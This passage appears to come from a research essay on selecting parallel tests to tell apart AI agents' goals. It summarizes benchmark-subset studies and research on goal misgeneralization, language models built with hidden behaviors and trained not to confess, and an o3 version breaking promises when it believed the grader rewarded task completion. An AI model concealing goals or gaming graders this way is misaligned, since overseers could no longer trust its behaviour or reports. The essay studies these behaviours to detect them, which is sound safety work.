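Storing the outcomes lets every rule be tested on the same random results, so fewer repetitions are needed to detect a difference between rules. With a thousand repetitions, a measured success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Accuracy and remaining uncertainty (entropy) are worth recording together, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does in its benchmark of how well language-model agents plan experiments to identify a hidden mechanism. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent tested, identified the mechanism more often and ended with lower entropy than a fixed design that spread its experiments evenly. A reference method that simulated each experiment and chose by expected information gain was even more accurate.

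A simulation that uses a single table treats its entries as exact. The system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) handles uncertain predictions better. Before collecting data, it draws many parameter values from the range that each rival theory allows and simulates the proposed experiment under each value. An evaluator could likewise draw the probability of doing the work in test A from a range such as 0.85 to 0.99 in each repetition, instead of fixing it at 0.95.

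One-at-a-time selection is a useful baseline even when nobody would use it in practice. *QuickScope* (2026), a method for finding hard benchmark questions, builds batches for parallel evaluation and compares them with a sequential process in which every evaluation returns its average result. Under its assumptions, the batch includes every configuration the sequential process would have sampled, with high probability. If the batch also includes other configurations, the ones from the sequential process get fewer samples each. An evaluator can check a batch of goal tests similarly, by counting the distinctions that one-at-a-time selection tests but the batch misses.

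### Checks that expose a bad result

A simulation that uses the same table to choose the tests and generate the outcomes will nearly always favor joint selection. The evaluator should therefore also generate outcomes from a deliberately altered table. The changes could include moving every entry toward one half, turning one test in ten into a coin toss, or giving several tests a shared error. The evaluator should then measure the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy, like the gap between 96.6% and 79% above. More runs will not close this gap when the tests share an error.

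To check whether a selection rule avoids redundant tests, the evaluator can add ten copies of the best test to the pool and repeat the simulation. A rule that now needs more runs is selecting redundant tests. BatchBALD passed this check on handwritten digits, where it needed the same number of labels after copies of the images were added. Exact copies are easy to recognize, so the evaluator should also add reworded copies with separately measured profiles, and pairs of tests that share most of their text but cover different questions.

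Another option is to plant faults in a real agent. Lin and colleagues put eight policy faults into each of two customer-service agents. Their tests detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent, while a rival tool's tests detected five and two. But the rival's test suites had fewer than a third as many tests, so the comparison doesn't show which tool made better use of each run. A fair comparison of selection rules would give each rule the same number of runs.

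The most convincing check uses agents whose goals are known. The data in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) would suit this check. Brown and Young trained small agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, or 27,600 episodes per agent.

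Most of those runs were redundant. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, so 24 scores capture most of what 276 tests measured. The results are already recorded, so an evaluator could test any selection rule on them without running an agent again.

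In the same study, agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, so knowing an agent's training goal does not fully establish its actual goal. An evaluator who used the second object as the right answer would mark some correct verdicts as wrong. The check works better if the evaluator takes the answer from the agent's full set of recorded choices.

An agent can also fail a test because it is incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) controls for this by testing agents on 256 levels where the true goal and a substitute goal lead to different behavior, and on another 256 where both lead to the same behavior. The agents did well on the second set, which suggests that they failed on the first because they pursued the wrong goal. Levels of the second kind score zero, like the coding task with the sound grader, so the evaluator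 has to add a few by hand.

The 56 language models with hidden behaviors that Sheshadri and colleagues built can serve as a test bed. Their automated investigator studied each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its best tool, which has another model write a varied set of prompts and runs them all at once. This is encouraging for varied parallel tests, but the tool also ran more prompts, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The gains were concentrated in models trained on documents and largely disappeared for models trained on demonstrations and then trained more thoroughly not to confess.

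In that study, giving the investigator summaries of conversations from a standard set of 106 scenarios lowered its overall success to 30.9%. With the summaries, it recognized models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Two sources of tests can perform similarly on average and still reveal different traits, so the evaluator should compare selection rules separately for each hypothesis.

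### Evidence from agent benchmarks

The most direct evidence on selecting tests for AI agents comes from Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*. They compared fourteen ways of choosing a subset of tasks on ten benchmarks, with published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. Most of the benchmarks test coding, and the others cover customer service, web browsing and general assistance. The strategies used only information about the tasks, such as their text and category, not agents' results. They judged each subset by how well it estimated an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark and how many of the agent's failures it revealed.

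*Category partition* was the best method overall for estimating success rates. It groups tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error report, then takes one task from each group in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it cut the cost of evaluating GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47 by running only 100 tasks. The estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points, less than the median error of 1.8 points over 13 agents.

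Most of that saving comes from running fewer tasks, since 100 random tasks would have cost about $45. Careful selection improves accuracy, as the median error with random tasks was 3.3 points. By the usual formula for sampling without replacement, random selection would need about 230 tasks, costing roughly $103, to reduce its error to 1.8 points. By the definition used here, careful selection therefore saved about 130 runs and $55.

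Even that saving is unreliable. With half of the benchmark, category partition had a median error of 2.8 points, worse than both its own result with a fifth of the tasks and random choice's 1.6 points. On a set of programming-contest problems, it was off by 13.8 points with a fifth of the tasks, versus 4.2 for random choice. It still had the best average rank across all ten benchmarks, significantly better than random choice.

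A different method worked best for finding failures. It had another language model rate each task on several aspects of difficulty, then picked the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the selected tasks revealed failures, compared with 27.4% of random ones. But hard tasks take longer to run, so the batch cost $80 instead of $45. Selecting by difficulty found 0.66 failures per dollar, compared with 0.61 for random choice. For the same number of failures, selecting by difficulty therefore saves nearly half the runs but only about 8% of the money, before counting the $8 spent on the ratings, which can be reused for other agents.

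To isolate the effect of diversity, Asgari and colleagues also ran three difficulty-based methods in two versions. One version took the hardest tasks, and the other spread its picks over groups of similar tasks within each level of difficulty. The table compares the median number of failures found with a fifth of the tasks.

| Difficulty method | SWE-bench Verified, without diversity | SWE-bench Verified, with diversity | Benchmarks where diversity found more | Same | Fewer |
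|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula based on the task's text | 34.0 | 39.0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| One overall rating by a language model | 34.0 | 46.0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Several ratings by a language model, combined | 53.0 | 51.1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Selecting diverse tasks helped most with the overall rating. That rating has only four levels, so many tasks tie, and the plain version breaks ties by the order in which the benchmark lists them. Diversity probably helped by replacing this arbitrary order. The combined ratings separate tasks more finely, but the diverse version loses some of that detail by sorting tasks into four broad bands. An evaluator with only rough scores for a pool of goal tests has more to gain from a diversity step than one with precise scores.

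None of this measures how well a batch identifies an agent's goal. Asgari and colleagues count successes and failures, and a grader-directed agent could have the same success rate as a user-directed one. Their results also suggest that a good batch for one purpose can be poor for another. One baseline preferred tasks that about half of the other agents had solved, because such tasks help to rank agents. Its estimates of success rates on SWE-bench Verified were off by 12.6 points, nearly four times the error from choosing tasks at random.

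### Studies of goals

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to select parallel tests to tell an AI agent's goals apart. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call for environments that isolate behavioral differences between agents, but they propose a research program and report no savings.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come close to addressing what to test. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then ran both on the same tasks. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively.

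This work measures the target question, but with a fixed set of evaluations. Each data point in the main coding comparison averages 14 evaluations of about 1,800 samples each, or roughly 25,000 samples in total. The team wanted to track a trend through training, which takes more data than choosing between a few hypotheses. Their recorded results could still be used to find the smallest number of those evaluations that would have led to the same conclusion.

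The closest work on selection itself is *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). A simulated expert acts on a hidden reward, and the learner chooses which environment to watch it in next. The goal is to recover a reward that predicts good behavior in every environment. The learner picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward still uncertain after earlier demonstrations.

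With 100 random mazes, this rule did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The gain depended on the pool, as in the 40-test example. When ten environments all revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. When they differed by similar amounts, the rule chose them about equally often, and its error on new environments was only slightly lower (2.86 against 3.15 on the paper's scale). When some were much more distinctive than others, its error was 12.63 against 19.59.

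Villin and colleagues also explain the gain with bounds on the error. If only one environment is informative and the rest are redundant, the bound for taking environments in turn grows with the number of environments. The bound for the active rule grows with the number of independent reward features that the environments can reveal. In the pool of 40 tests, those numbers would be 40 and 4. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they do not predict a tenfold saving.

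Their main method still chooses one environment at a time. They prove a looser guarantee for a variant that fixes the whole list before the first demonstration, which is the closest match to a parallel batch. The expert is much easier to study than a language-model agent because it follows a known model of noisy behavior and cannot recognize a test. If the expert's behavior fits a slightly different reward from the true one, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations are collected.

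*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects a set of feedback from 50 environments. Rewards learned from this set carried over to new environments better than rewards learned from the same amount of uniformly chosen feedback. However, the teacher selecting the feedback already knows the true reward, which an evaluator is still trying to find.

Work in psychology comes closer to the problem of telling hypotheses apart. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that turns rival theories of how people judge randomness into working models, generates 100 to 300 candidate questions, and picks those with the highest expected information gain across the models. It then recruits participants online and analyzes their answers. An evaluator could follow the same steps, using hypotheses about an agent's goals in place of the theories and scenarios in place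 of the questions.
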